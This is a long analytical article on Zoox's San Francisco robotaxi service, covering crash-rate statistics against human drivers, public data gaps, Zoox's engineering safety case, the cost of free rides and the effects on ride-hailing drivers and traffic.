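Whether a fault recurs after a fix would be better evidence. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and updated their software after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The update evidently didn't fully fix the fault. Zoox has no publicly known comparable repeat of a fault it had declared fixed, which supports the company's view.

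However, neither a clean record nor California's 50,000 test miles prove much about rare faults. An uncorrected fault that causes one crash a year on average has a 37 per cent chance of causing none in a given year. Zoox also told NHTSA that the fire was the only event of its kind, but did not say how many times its vehicles had encountered heavy smoke. One failure in two encounters would be much more alarming than one in a thousand.

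The lane crossings are a better test of the update because Zoox counted so many, 62 in just over three months. If its vehicles drove the same distance in the next three months and crossed lines only 10 times, the update clearly helped. Zoox must have these figures, but its recall filing doesn't cover the period after the update.

California may soon have data on braking events, miles driven, system failures and immobilized vehicles. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out monthly and quarterly reports on these, under rules that took effect on 28 April. Comparing the reports before and after each software update would show whether hard braking and breakdowns become rarer per mile. The smoke fault would still be difficult to judge because robotaxis seldom encounter fires. Zoox would have to stage such scenes on a closed course to show that the repair works.

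## How to judge whether the rides are safe

Zoox's robotaxis have not driven far enough for crash statistics to show whether they injure people more or less often than human drivers do. The San Francisco service might accumulate enough mileage within a year or so to compare injuries of any kind. Serious injuries are much rarer, so comparing those would take several times Zoox's present mileage. For now, the case that the rides are safe depends mostly on Zoox's engineering evidence, which the company has published only in outline.

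### Comparing crash rates

A fair comparison with human drivers takes five steps:

1. Count the miles the robotaxi has driven with no human driver on board.
2. Choose one type of crash and count how many happened in those miles, whoever was at fault.
3. Find out how often human drivers have that type of crash on similar streets.
4. Divide the robotaxi's crashes by its miles and compare the two rates.
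5. Work out how much of the difference could be luck.

Zoox has given only round mileage totals for all its cities combined: nearly 2 million miles by March 2026 and more than 3 million by early August.

The most useful crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco come from Waymo, which calculates them to assess its own cars. Waymo starts with crashes that drivers reported to the police, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. By this method, for every million miles they drive in San Francisco, human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes, 6.71 crashes with any injury and 1.93 in which an airbag goes off. A serious-injury crash kills somebody or causes an injury that police record as incapacitating.

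### Serious injuries

Suppose that Zoox's robotaxis had no serious-injury crashes in their first 3 million miles. No known report contradicts this, but confirming it would require checking every robotaxi crash that Zoox has reported to NHTSA. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists three Zoox crashes for June and July 2026, only one of which involved a robotaxi. It matches vehicles by partial identification numbers, so it may miss some crashes.

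A vehicle that averages three crashes over some distance still has about a 5 per cent chance of covering it without one. Statisticians therefore take three divided by the number of crash-free miles as the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate. For 2 million crash-free miles, the limit is 1.5 crashes per million miles. For 3 million, it is 1.0, still more than twice the human rate of 0.39.

| Miles with no serious-injury crash | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
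|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.5 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 3 million | 1.0 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 7.7 million | 0.39 | 3.0 | 5% |

Ordinary San Francisco drivers would have nearly a one-in-three chance of covering 3 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. To show an improvement over them, Zoox would need to drive about 7.7 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. It added roughly 1 million miles between late March and early August, and at that pace it would reach 7.7 million in the spring of 2028.

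The robotaxi is likely to cover 7.7 million miles without a serious-injury crash only if it is far safer than a human driver. If it had half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers, it would probably have one or two over that distance. At that crash rate, Zoox would need about 50 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take around 17 years with today's fleet.

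The human rate is also uncertain. Waymo put it at 0.44 in figures through March 2026, but it fell to 0.39 three months later as the company updated its data and drove in different places. Zoox is restricted to streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, where crashes tend to be less severe, so the right human rate for its streets is probably even lower, which would make an improvement harder to prove. Much of Zoox's mileage also comes from Las Vegas, for which Waymo gives no human rate.

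### Injuries of any kind

More common crashes can be used to judge safety sooner. Zoox must report its mileage to the CPUC, and Platform Aeronaut, which compiles regulators' files, has added up the monthly totals. From January to June 2026, Zoox drove about 333,000 miles of passenger service in California, including 302,000 in electric vehicles. The robotaxis are electric and the Toyota test cars are not, so 302,000 is a reasonable estimate of the robotaxis' share, though a few of those miles may have been in Foster City.

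Human drivers in San Francisco would have had about two injury crashes over 302,000 miles. Zoox's robotaxis had at least one over the same distance, the January collision with a parked Cadillac's door. One crash is a rate of 3.3 per million miles, about half the human rate, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 15.7, more than double the human rate. This record is consistent with the robotaxis being either much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

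If the Cadillac crash remained the only injury crash, Zoox would have shown an improvement after about 700,000 miles. At June's pace of 68,000 miles a month, its electric vehicles would reach that total around the end of 2026. A second injury crash would raise the required distance to about 940,000 miles, which they would reach in the spring of 2027.

Anyone doing this calculation would first need to look for injury crashes that never made the news. The human rate is adjusted upward because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 4.6 per million miles, and Zoox would need roughly 50 per cent more miles.

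### Why takeovers and crash counts mislead

Until this year, the most widely quoted safety figure in California was the number of times test drivers took over from the software. In 2026, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used it to criticize Nuro, another self-driving company, whose takeovers had risen from 103 to 244 in a year. The group also noted that Zoox's rate had improved.

A driver may take over to prevent a crash or just because they are nervous. A company will report more takeovers if it tells its staff to intervene early, and it can lower its rate by testing on easier streets. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that takeover reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports are even less useful for Zoox, because all of its takeovers come from its converted cars.

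The state's new reports on hard braking may not help much either. The DMV's proposal in February counted braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher. If the final rules kept that threshold, the reports would leave out any hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis on San Francisco's slower streets.

Crash counts are a misleading measure of safety. Zoox had 41 collisions in California in 2025 and reported 1,213,646 test miles there over nearly the same twelve months, or about 34 collisions per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in a study of four cities, according to TechSpot. Comparing the two rates makes Zoox look about eight times as dangerous as a human driver, but the human rate includes only crashes reported to police.

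Most of that difference comes from what counts as a crash. Self-driving companies must report scrapes that most human drivers would consider too minor to report. In 41 per cent of the reported Waymo crashes with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 per cent of the industry's crashes to the police. If that share applied to Zoox, an ordinary person would have reported about nine of its crashes, or 7.4 per million miles.

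That is still higher than 4.06, but it isn't good evidence that Zoox is worse than human drivers. The 22 per cent is an industry average, most of the vehicles were probably test cars with safety drivers, and San Francisco has more injury crashes per mile than the other large cities in Waymo's data. With only nine crashes, luck also matters a great deal.

A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so the national figure for human drivers has to count crashed vehicles too, rather than crashes. Because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, counting crashes makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as counting crashed vehicles does.

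Taking a ride is even weaker evidence of safety. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five rides its writer took in San Francisco in autumn 2026: three in Waymos, one in a Zoox and one in a Tesla. The writer noticed only one possible mistake, a minor one by the Zoox. But human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even 100 perfect rides would be little evidence of safety. The writer also gave the Zoox ride less weight because it ran from the Rider Lounge to one of about a dozen hand-picked destinations, which may be easier to reach than the rest of the city.

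### What the Waymo studies found

Two large analyses published in 2026 compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo did one itself. The other, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), was done for IIHS and used crash reports from NHTSA and mileage data from Waymo.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
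| Crashes compared | Those causing injuries or setting off airbags | Those a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the areas Waymo serves | Police-reported crashes in the same areas and years |
| Result, all cities | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes; 82% fewer with any injury | 68% fewer |
| Result, San Francisco | 94% fewer serious-injury crashes; 90% fewer with any injury | 35% fewer |

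Waymo (2026) released its latest figures on 24 September. They replace the figures it used in August, which were 220 million miles and 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. In the new figures, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer and those with cyclists 86 per cent rarer. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48 per cent, presumably because Waymo's software has little control over the driver behind.

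Waymo has a stake in the result, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the mileage and crash list, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

The IIHS researchers had to do much of their work by hand. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that happened off public roads or involved no real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and decided which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if, for example, someone complained of pain but left the scene. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. They also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

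The improvement in San Francisco, 35 per cent, is much smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that cities may differ in which crashes reach the police. If San Francisco's police took fewer reports of minor crashes, human drivers there would appear to crash less often than they do. These differences should matter less for severe crashes, where Waymo's own data for the city show a large improvement.

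Both analyses compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. Streetsblog USA considers that standard far too low. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would want to know how the robotaxi compares with a sober professional driver, but Waymo says there are no public data on crashes per mile for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Comparing robotaxis with the average driver still makes sense for a city deciding whether they make its streets safer overall.

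Insurance claims can help account for unreported crashes. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re built a benchmark for human drivers from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, adjusted for postcode and for who was responsible. Zoox could use the same method if it released its claims.

### Why Waymo's results do not apply to Zoox

Waymo's results show that software can drive in San Francisco with far fewer injuries than people cause, but not that Zoox's software can. The two companies use different software, sensors and vehicles, and they find and correct mistakes in different ways. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied.

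The IIHS data included 10 Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 89, including those with safety drivers, and Cruise had 50. These numbers don't show which company was safest because only Waymo supplied its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo has also driven about 90 times as far as Zoox without a driver, including 82 million miles in the Bay Area, so it has had many more chances to meet rare situations and correct its responses. Zoox can still use Waymo's human-driver benchmark and method of comparison.

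### What the public can check

Zoox and the three agencies each publish part of the information needed to calculate a crash rate.

| Publisher | Available to the public | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Round totals of miles and riders; an outline of its safety case | Miles by city; its safety target; its current estimate of risk |
| NHTSA | Reports on individual crashes | Miles driven; details withheld as confidential |
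| DMV | California collision reports; yearly test miles and takeovers | A simple way to match crashes to driverless miles |
| CPUC | Quarterly trips, passengers, miles and stoppages | Redacted entries; driving outside passenger service |

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA within five days and others once a month. Electrek found that Zoox and Waymo described what happened in each crash, while Tesla withheld every description. But the public versions of Zoox's reports have gaps. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14152* concerns a converted Zoox car that stopped abruptly after a left turn in San Francisco in February 2026, causing the car behind to run into it. The street names are blacked out, so a reader can't look up the speed limit or visit the junction.

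NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that its data may be incomplete or unverified. Companies also differ in how much they know about their crashes. A 2025 change to the reporting rules excluded some minor incidents, so a fall in reports since then does not necessarily mean that vehicles became safer.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi company to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. Zoox's filings with the CPUC now partly fill that gap for California, because the agency requires more detailed data from any pilot company that gives over 300 rides in a quarter. In these filings, Zoox reported 13,386 California trips in June 2026, or about 3,100 a week.

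Zoox's data also cover stoppages, when a vehicle stands still but should be moving. The driverless file for April to June contains 935 entries. If each is a separate stoppage, the robotaxis had roughly ten a day, or one about every 190 miles. A brief stop in a quiet street harms no one, so the count is a poor measure of injuries, but stoppages matter to anyone stuck behind the vehicle.

These filings may be incomplete or contain errors. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Zoox has claimed that parts of its reports are confidential, and the agency withholds those parts while it reviews the claims. In February 2026, Zoox corrected its driverless passenger counts for two quarters of 2025 after finding errors in how it collected the data.

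Some harm never appears in crash statistics. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes workplace records, obtained by TechCrunch, of at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. Zoox test drivers said the converted cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how often the robotaxi brakes too hard with passengers on board, but Zoox could easily show this by publishing the number of hard stops per thousand miles.

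### Arguing from engineering evidence

A company whose vehicles have driven few miles can still argue that they are safe by estimating how often each part of the service might fail. In its safety case, Zoox divides the risk into three parts: the driving software, the vehicle, and the people and procedures that run the fleet.

The safety estimate for the software comes from simulation and road tests. For the vehicle, engineers list what could break, rate how dangerous each failure would be and set requirements to match. They then introduce faults in simulation, on test equipment and in vehicles on closed courses to check that the backup systems respond. The third estimate covers operations, including help from remote staff.

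Zoox adds these risks together and expresses the total as miles per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved. Suppose the software would cause 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, vehicle faults 0.1 and operations 0.2. The total would be 2.3 per million, or one injury crash every 435,000 miles. (These numbers are invented, because Zoox has not published its own.)

Zoox compares its total with crash rates for human drivers, which it calculates from federal data and adjusts for the speeds of the roads its vehicles use. It repeats the comparison before any safety-related change to its software, hardware or procedures, and doesn't make the change if the total misses its target.

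Zoox also checks its predictions against what happens on the road. Zoox's Qi Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles were enough for "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions. If Zoox had predicted 30, for example, and its vehicles had 31, it could reasonably trust that part of the model. But American drivers travel tens of millions of miles for each death, so 3 million miles are too few to directly test a prediction about deaths.

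The published framework's most serious weakness is that it contains no results. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, but Popa (2026) points out in *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall* that the company never defines "significantly" or gives the rate its fleet has reached. The phrase could describe an improvement of 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Axios also noted that no independent body has certified the method.

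The method can also miss dangers that nobody thought to include. Zoox's software presumably passed a safety review before a robotaxi drove into a smoky fire scene in June. A model that adds up the known risks correctly will still underestimate the total if a large risk is missing. Zoox looks for missing risks with hazard analysis and road testing, but no company can show that its list is complete.

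Still, waiting for crash statistics would be impractical. Understanding Robots describes how regulators want proof of safety before they allow a large service, but only a large service can produce the crash data. A safety case is a way to start small with some evidence, and to assess new software before anyone rides with it. Crash records describe software that the company may already have replaced.

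Waymo also uses a safety case, despite its 271 million miles. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023) describe its goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which they break down into several layers. Waymo uses this kind of review to decide whether its software is ready, then checks the review against crash data. Zoox's approach is therefore normal for the industry, but unlike Zoox, Waymo has a large public crash record that outsiders can compare with its results.

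Zoox could greatly strengthen its case by publishing its predictions in advance, along with its miles in each city. If it predicted two injury crashes per million miles, for instance, its vehicles should have about six in the next 3 million. If that prediction were right, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of twelve or more, so that many crashes would be good reason to think the model was wrong.

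## What free rides cost Zoox, and what they mean for rivals and drivers

Zoox gives up perhaps $60,000 a week in fares by offering free rides in San Francisco. That is little compared with the more than $10 billion it expects to spend building up its robotaxi business. Its main expenses are the vehicles, the staff and a factory that has so far run well below capacity. Zoox's fleet is too small to have taken much work from the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, although Waymo, with about a hundred times as many trips in California, may have.

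### The lost fares

Zoox gave about 10,000 rides a week nationally in September 2026. At an assumed $20 each, those rides were worth $200,000 a week, or about $10 million a year. Zoox gave up only part of that sum, because some of the rides were paid rides in Las Vegas.

Zoox's reports to the CPUC allow a closer estimate for San Francisco. Platform Aeronaut counts roughly 3,100 California trips a week for June. At $20 each, those trips would have brought in $62,000 a week, or a little over $3 million a year. A few were probably in Foster City or in converted test cars, but the service has also grown since June.

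If anything, the assumed fare is too high. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives average Bay Area prices of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, using data from Obi, a price-comparison company. Zoox charges slightly more than Uber and Lyft in Las Vegas, but its California trips averaged 2.5 miles in June, compared with 3.9 for Waymo. At $15 a ride, the loss falls to about $47,000 a week, or less if some people rode only because the trip was free.

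### What Zoox learns from the rides

Zoox changed the seats in its production model after hearing from early riders, according to *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* (Moon, 2026). Ordinary riders have luggage, bad backs and unusual destinations that a test team might not think of, though employees might have noticed the same problems with the seats.

Zoox also learns from the rides how to run a taxi service, which is a different skill from driving safely. It has to keep vehicles near people who want rides and avoid having vehicles drive around empty. The figures below come from its California reports and include some miles in test cars.

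| Month, 2026 | Trips | Miles driven to each pick-up | Miles per trip with riders | Share of all miles with riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,476 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 25% |
| February | 7,441 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 29% |
| March | 11,036 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 32% |
| April | 10,209 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 32% |
| May | 12,856 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 45% |
| June | 13,386 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 43% |

Trips suddenly became longer in May, which suggests that Zoox opened much of the eastern half of the city to riders around then. Vehicles also drove nearly twice as far to reach each rider, as one would expect when the same fleet covers four times the area.

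Zoox can't learn from free rides how many people will pay, so it has to find out in Las Vegas, where it charges fares. The early evidence there is hard to interpret. The national ride count for September looks low compared with the number of riders Zoox was adding before the Las Vegas fares began, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. If ridership did drop sharply, that would be a bad sign for San Francisco.

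### Making a strange vehicle familiar

Much of Zoox's marketing centres on the Rider Lounge. CoStar News reported that Zoox told the city's planning department nothing would be on sale there, but that it might run promotions with restaurants and hotels. By early September, Zoox had held more than half a dozen events at the lounge, including a happy hour with free canned wine, La Nación reported. Zoox also sponsors the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and local festivals, often bringing a vehicle for people to sit in. It has also made deals with social media influencers.

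Wolfsbane, which has a Michelin star, is one of Zoox's eight restaurant partners. Carrie Blease, who runs it with her husband, told the newspaper that Zoox had contacted her through a hospitality agency. She isn't a great fan of driverless cars and often gets stuck behind Waymos, but Zoox seemed a little more local to her. She was excited when some diners arrived in one. She has never ridden in one because she likes to chat with the driver.

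There is little evidence beyond anecdotes that any of this works. Vita Shafiro, the tourist who came across the lounge by chance, said she wanted to invest in the company. Trips more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but most of that growth came by March, before the lounge opened. They rose again in May, when the lounge opened and the service area apparently expanded, so the two effects can't be separated. In June, when the restaurant trips began, average daily trips rose by about 8 per cent.

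Zoox also controls how many people it admits from the waiting list, so the number of trips partly reflects its own invitations. Asking new members where they first heard of the service would be a better test of the marketing. Zoox may well do this, but it has not published any results.

Jonah Berger, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, told the newspaper that robotaxi companies are still selling the idea of a driverless taxi, and that this matters more for now than beating rivals. If he is right, some of Zoox's marketing helps Waymo. Zoox also benefits from the thousands of Waymo cars that have already gotten San Franciscans used to empty driver's seats.

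### Competing with Waymo

Waymo reported at least 1.35 million trips in California in June, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo completes as many trips in about seven hours as Zoox does in a month. Waymo's total includes Los Angeles, so Zoox's share in San Francisco alone is higher than 1 per cent, but still small.

Waymo has no competitor in California for paid robotaxi rides. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) explains that the other companies with CPUC robotaxi permits are not allowed to charge for rides, and that Tesla's Bay Area cars have an employee in the driver's seat.

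Free rides should draw customers from a rival that charges nearly $20, but Zoox has too few vehicles to take many. Waymo's California trips fell by about 106,000 between May and June. That is eight times Zoox's total for June, so Zoox could account for only a small part of the fall even if all its riders had switched from Waymo.

In March, Zoox announced a partnership to offer its vehicles through the Uber app, in Las Vegas from the summer and in Los Angeles from mid-2027, the Los Angeles Times reported. The announced plans did not include San Francisco. Uber already has customers, so Zoox would not have to open a lounge in every city to find them. But Uber presumably takes part of the fare, and riders who order through its app may come to think of Zoox as another kind of Uber.

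### The real expenses

Neither Amazon nor Zoox appears to publish Zoox's annual spending or the cost of building one vehicle. The best public indication is Jesse Levinson's statement to Axios in August 2026 that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to scale up its technology. He also said Amazon understood that the project would need more time and capital than Zoox had projected. A year of lost San Francisco fares would be about 0.03 per cent of $10 billion, the lowest total that fits his words.

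Levinson had also warned that Zoox would not earn revenue meaningful to Amazon for at least several more years (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). He expects each robotaxi eventually to bring in considerably more than it costs to run. Even then, the company as a whole could still lose money, because running costs don't include the billions spent on developing the technology.

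Zoox builds its vehicles in a former bus factory in Hayward, across the bay from San Francisco. The 220,000-square-foot plant will eventually be able to make more than 10,000 robotaxis a year, according to Mathews (2025) in *Amazon-owned Zoox just opened a 220,000-square-foot manufacturing facility*. Transport Topics' *Amazon Ramps Up Zoox Robotaxi Factory* reported that in 2025 the 21-station assembly line was making one vehicle a day, and that Zoox hoped to reach three an hour the next year. Even at three an hour, the line would have to run for about 13 hours every weekday to make 10,000 a year.

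By August 2026 Zoox had built just over 100 vehicles. At one per working day, it could have made that many in five months, so the line must have been slow or idle for much of the time since the plant opened. Holding back was sensible because the vehicles could not yet earn fares and Zoox was about to introduce a revised model.

An underused factory makes each vehicle very expensive. If the plant cost $50 million a year to run, for example, that would add $500,000 to each vehicle at 100 a year but only $20,000 at 2,500. (Zoox has not published the real figure.)

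The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is a quarter of the factory's stated capacity. By June 2026 the plant could make up to 100 vehicles a week, according to Moon, enough to reach the annual limit in less than six months. At that rate Zoox could double its present fleet in about a week, so neither the factory nor the federal limit explains why the fleet is still so small. State permits, software readiness and the supply of depots and staff are more likely reasons.

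In October, World Journal reported that Zoox had leased two more buildings in Hayward totaling more than 350,000 square feet, more than doubling its space there. A spokesperson said the buildings would support a larger fleet but declined to say exactly how. Zoox doesn't need more assembly space to reach the federal limit, so it may want the buildings for storage or maintenance, or it may expect the limit to rise.

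### What would make the service pay

Each Zoox gives about 100 rides a week, or 14 a day, compared with about 18 a day for each Waymo. At $20 a ride, a Zoox would take in about $104,000 a year.

If a vehicle costs $250,000 and lasts five years, that works out to $50,000 a year. If Zoox also needs one employee, costing $100,000 a year, for every two vehicles, that adds another $50,000 per vehicle and leaves $4,000 a year for electricity, insurance, repairs and parking. These costs are invented, but they help compare ways Zoox could improve the result.

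| Change | Gain per vehicle per year |
|---|---|
| Charge $25 a ride instead of $20 | $26,000 |
| Give 18 rides a day instead of 14 | $27,000 |
| Build the vehicle for $125,000 instead of $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Employ one person for every four vehicles instead of two | $25,000 |

Raising fares is the least promising option, since Uber and Lyft already charge less than $20. Giving more rides per day looks easier, because Waymo does it and more than half of Zoox's June miles in California were driven without riders. Even without the test cars, that share would be about half. A denser fleet would help, since vehicles would more often finish a trip near the next rider.

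Zoox needs to operate with far fewer staff per vehicle. Natasha Nair, an analyst at the research firm Third Bridge, told The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* that robotaxi companies must reduce human support and the time vehicles spend charging or under maintenance. Zoox's large battery should help with charging. Remote staff are harder to cut when the fleet is small, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, whether that person looks after ten vehicles or fifty.

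Zoox's vehicles have four seats but averaged 1.2 passengers per California trip in June. Because a group of friends normally pays one fare, filling more seats would bring in more money only if Zoox charged by the seat or sold the empty ones to strangers. Many people dislike sharing with strangers, and sitting face to face might not help.

Fares may have to fall in the long run. S&P Global projects that a robotaxi business will probably need prices near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for a human-driven ride, according to Gridwise (2026), which tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings. The Daily Upside puts the human-driven ride at about $2 a mile and the cost of owning and running a car at as little as 77 cents a mile. Fares close to that cost could attract people who now own cars.

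Zoox could not survive on fares of $1 a mile with its present trips. A 2.5-mile ride would sell for $2.50, and a vehicle giving 14 of them a day would take in about $13,000 a year. To earn $104,000 a year, it would have to carry passengers for 285 miles every day, which would take more than 11 hours at a constant 25 mph. Cheap fares therefore depend on longer trips and faster roads as well as cheaper vehicles. In San Francisco, Zoox needs regulators to raise its speed limit before it can offer longer trips or use faster roads.

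### What has happened to drivers' earnings

The evidence on ride-hailing drivers is mixed, and none of the American figures isolates the effect of robotaxis. Gridwise's January 2026 report compared drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with those nationwide, using a database of more than 800 million trips. In the five cities, trips per hour fell by 5.3 per cent in a year, about twice the national decline. Hourly pay fell in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix but rose by about 2 per cent nationally.

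Drivers' earnings in San Francisco look better over a longer period. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Drivers in the city earned 16 per cent more in the later quarter, though the median rider paid $16.95 in both. Much of the increase came from Uber and Lyft keeping a smaller share, as the median platform fee fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64.

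If drivers received the whole saving, their pay per trip would have risen by roughly 10 per cent. The rest of the increase must have come from elsewhere, such as more trips, longer hours or bonuses. A driver could earn less per hour but more per quarter by working longer. Average earnings would also rise if part-time drivers quit.

Competition from Waymo may have forced Uber and Lyft to accept smaller fees to keep drivers and riders. A statewide change is a less likely explanation, because the fee rate fell by 46 per cent in San Francisco but only 3 per cent in Los Angeles. Drivers in Los Angeles have also been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

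Official figures show that employment at San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7 per cent in 2024, and total pay by 14 per cent. These figures probably leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are not employees. They also predate much of the growth of Waymo, whose monthly trips in California more than doubled between December 2024 and December 2025.

Research from China is more worrying. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) describes a study of taxi drivers in Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. The researchers analysed more than 200,000 daily observations from 2024 and found that drivers' average daily income fell by 11 per cent after robotaxis arrived. Drivers also worked longer, felt more stressed and began looking for other jobs. The percentage may not be the same in San Francisco, where fares and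 the taxi trade are different, but the study shows that robotaxis can hurt drivers even when people keep taking taxis.

### How much of this could be due to Zoox?

Zoox's free rides have had very little effect on drivers. Zoox opened to the public in San Francisco only six weeks before the end of 2025, so it can't have caused the falls in trips and hourly pay that Gridwise measured that year.

A driver who makes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week completes 80 trips. If every Zoox rider would otherwise have taken an Uber, Lyft or taxi, the company's weekly California rides in June 2026 would have replaced the work of about 39 such drivers. The true number is lower because some riders were sightseeing, and others would have walked, taken a bus or called a Waymo.

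That would change if Zoox grew to the federal limit. It could deploy at most 5,000 vehicles over the two years of its exemption. If each gave 100 rides a week, Zoox would give 500,000 rides a week nationally, as many as Waymo did in September. By the same arithmetic, it would take more than 6,000 full-time drivers to give that many rides.

### What drivers and companies want

On 9 January 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers protested at the CPUC's San Francisco headquarters. They asked regulators to take self-driving taxis off the streets for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance spoke at a CPUC conference the same day. It later argued in its *Reply Comments on Email Ruling Providing Questions for Prehearing Conference* (2026) that Waymo had not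 adequately answered questions about the December power cut.

Mark Gruberg, a board member of the alliance who has driven taxis for about 40 years, told CBS News that one badly placed car could paralyse the airport's entrances. He also said a driver can sense trouble developing and often stop it. Drivers have a financial reason to oppose robotaxis, but the power cut supports part of their case about stopped vehicles.

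The companies talk more about growth. Waymo (2025) credits its service with helping to generate tens of millions of dollars in extra economic activity for the San Francisco region through tourism. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, has argued that self-driving cars will expand the market. Both claims come from companies that stand to gain, and a larger market does not guarantee drivers a larger share.

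Drivers may soon work on the same apps as robotaxis. Researchers from UCLA, Amazon and Northwestern modelled platforms that use both, and found that a badly managed transition could worsen service for customers and reduce drivers' income, according to UCLA Anderson Review. For instance, if an app gave robotaxis the best trips first, drivers might wait longer between jobs and quit, leaving too few for busy evenings. Zoox's partnership with Uber could create this problem in Las Vegas and Los Angeles.

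The city wants to keep its taxis. Kirschbaum, who directs San Francisco's transport agency, tells taxi drivers in *Waymo on Market Street* that taxis are part of the city's safety net, especially for older and disabled people, and promises to continue programmes that support them. Zoox can't replace that service while its vehicles exclude people who must stay in their wheelchairs.

### The jobs Zoox creates

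Zoox said its Hayward factory would create hundreds of jobs in logistics, operations and assembly, CoStar News reported. The company expects hundreds more from its expansion into Phoenix and Dallas, which includes a centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, for fleet operations, remote guidance and rider support, according to CNA's *Amazon's Zoox to launch command hub in Arizona*. For a San Francisco driver who loses work to Zoox, the new jobs may therefore be in another state.

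For now, Zoox probably employs many more people than it has displaced, because it has about 100 vehicles and is still developing its technology. That will have to change if the business is to make money. A study from George Washington University, cited by The Daily Upside, estimates that switching to robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. Some work would remain. In Nashville, where Lyft offers Waymo rides, human drivers are starting to clean, maintain and move the robotaxis, according to The Irish Times.

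### Traffic and public transport

Robotaxis add to traffic when they drive around empty. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* found that a passenger was on board for only about 54 per cent of the 86 million miles that Waymo reported for its California service from August 2023 to December 2025. The share rose at first, then levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025 even as the service kept growing. Ordinary ride-hailing is not much better, since earlier research that he cites found that its drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a paying passenger.

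Zoox did worse in June, when it had riders aboard for 43 per cent of its miles. It drove 5.7 miles for every trip that carried someone 2.5 miles. A private car would have driven only the 2.5 miles, plus any spent looking for parking. But Zoox drove about 2,500 miles a day, less than 1 per cent of Waymo's total in California, so its effect on the city's traffic must be tiny.

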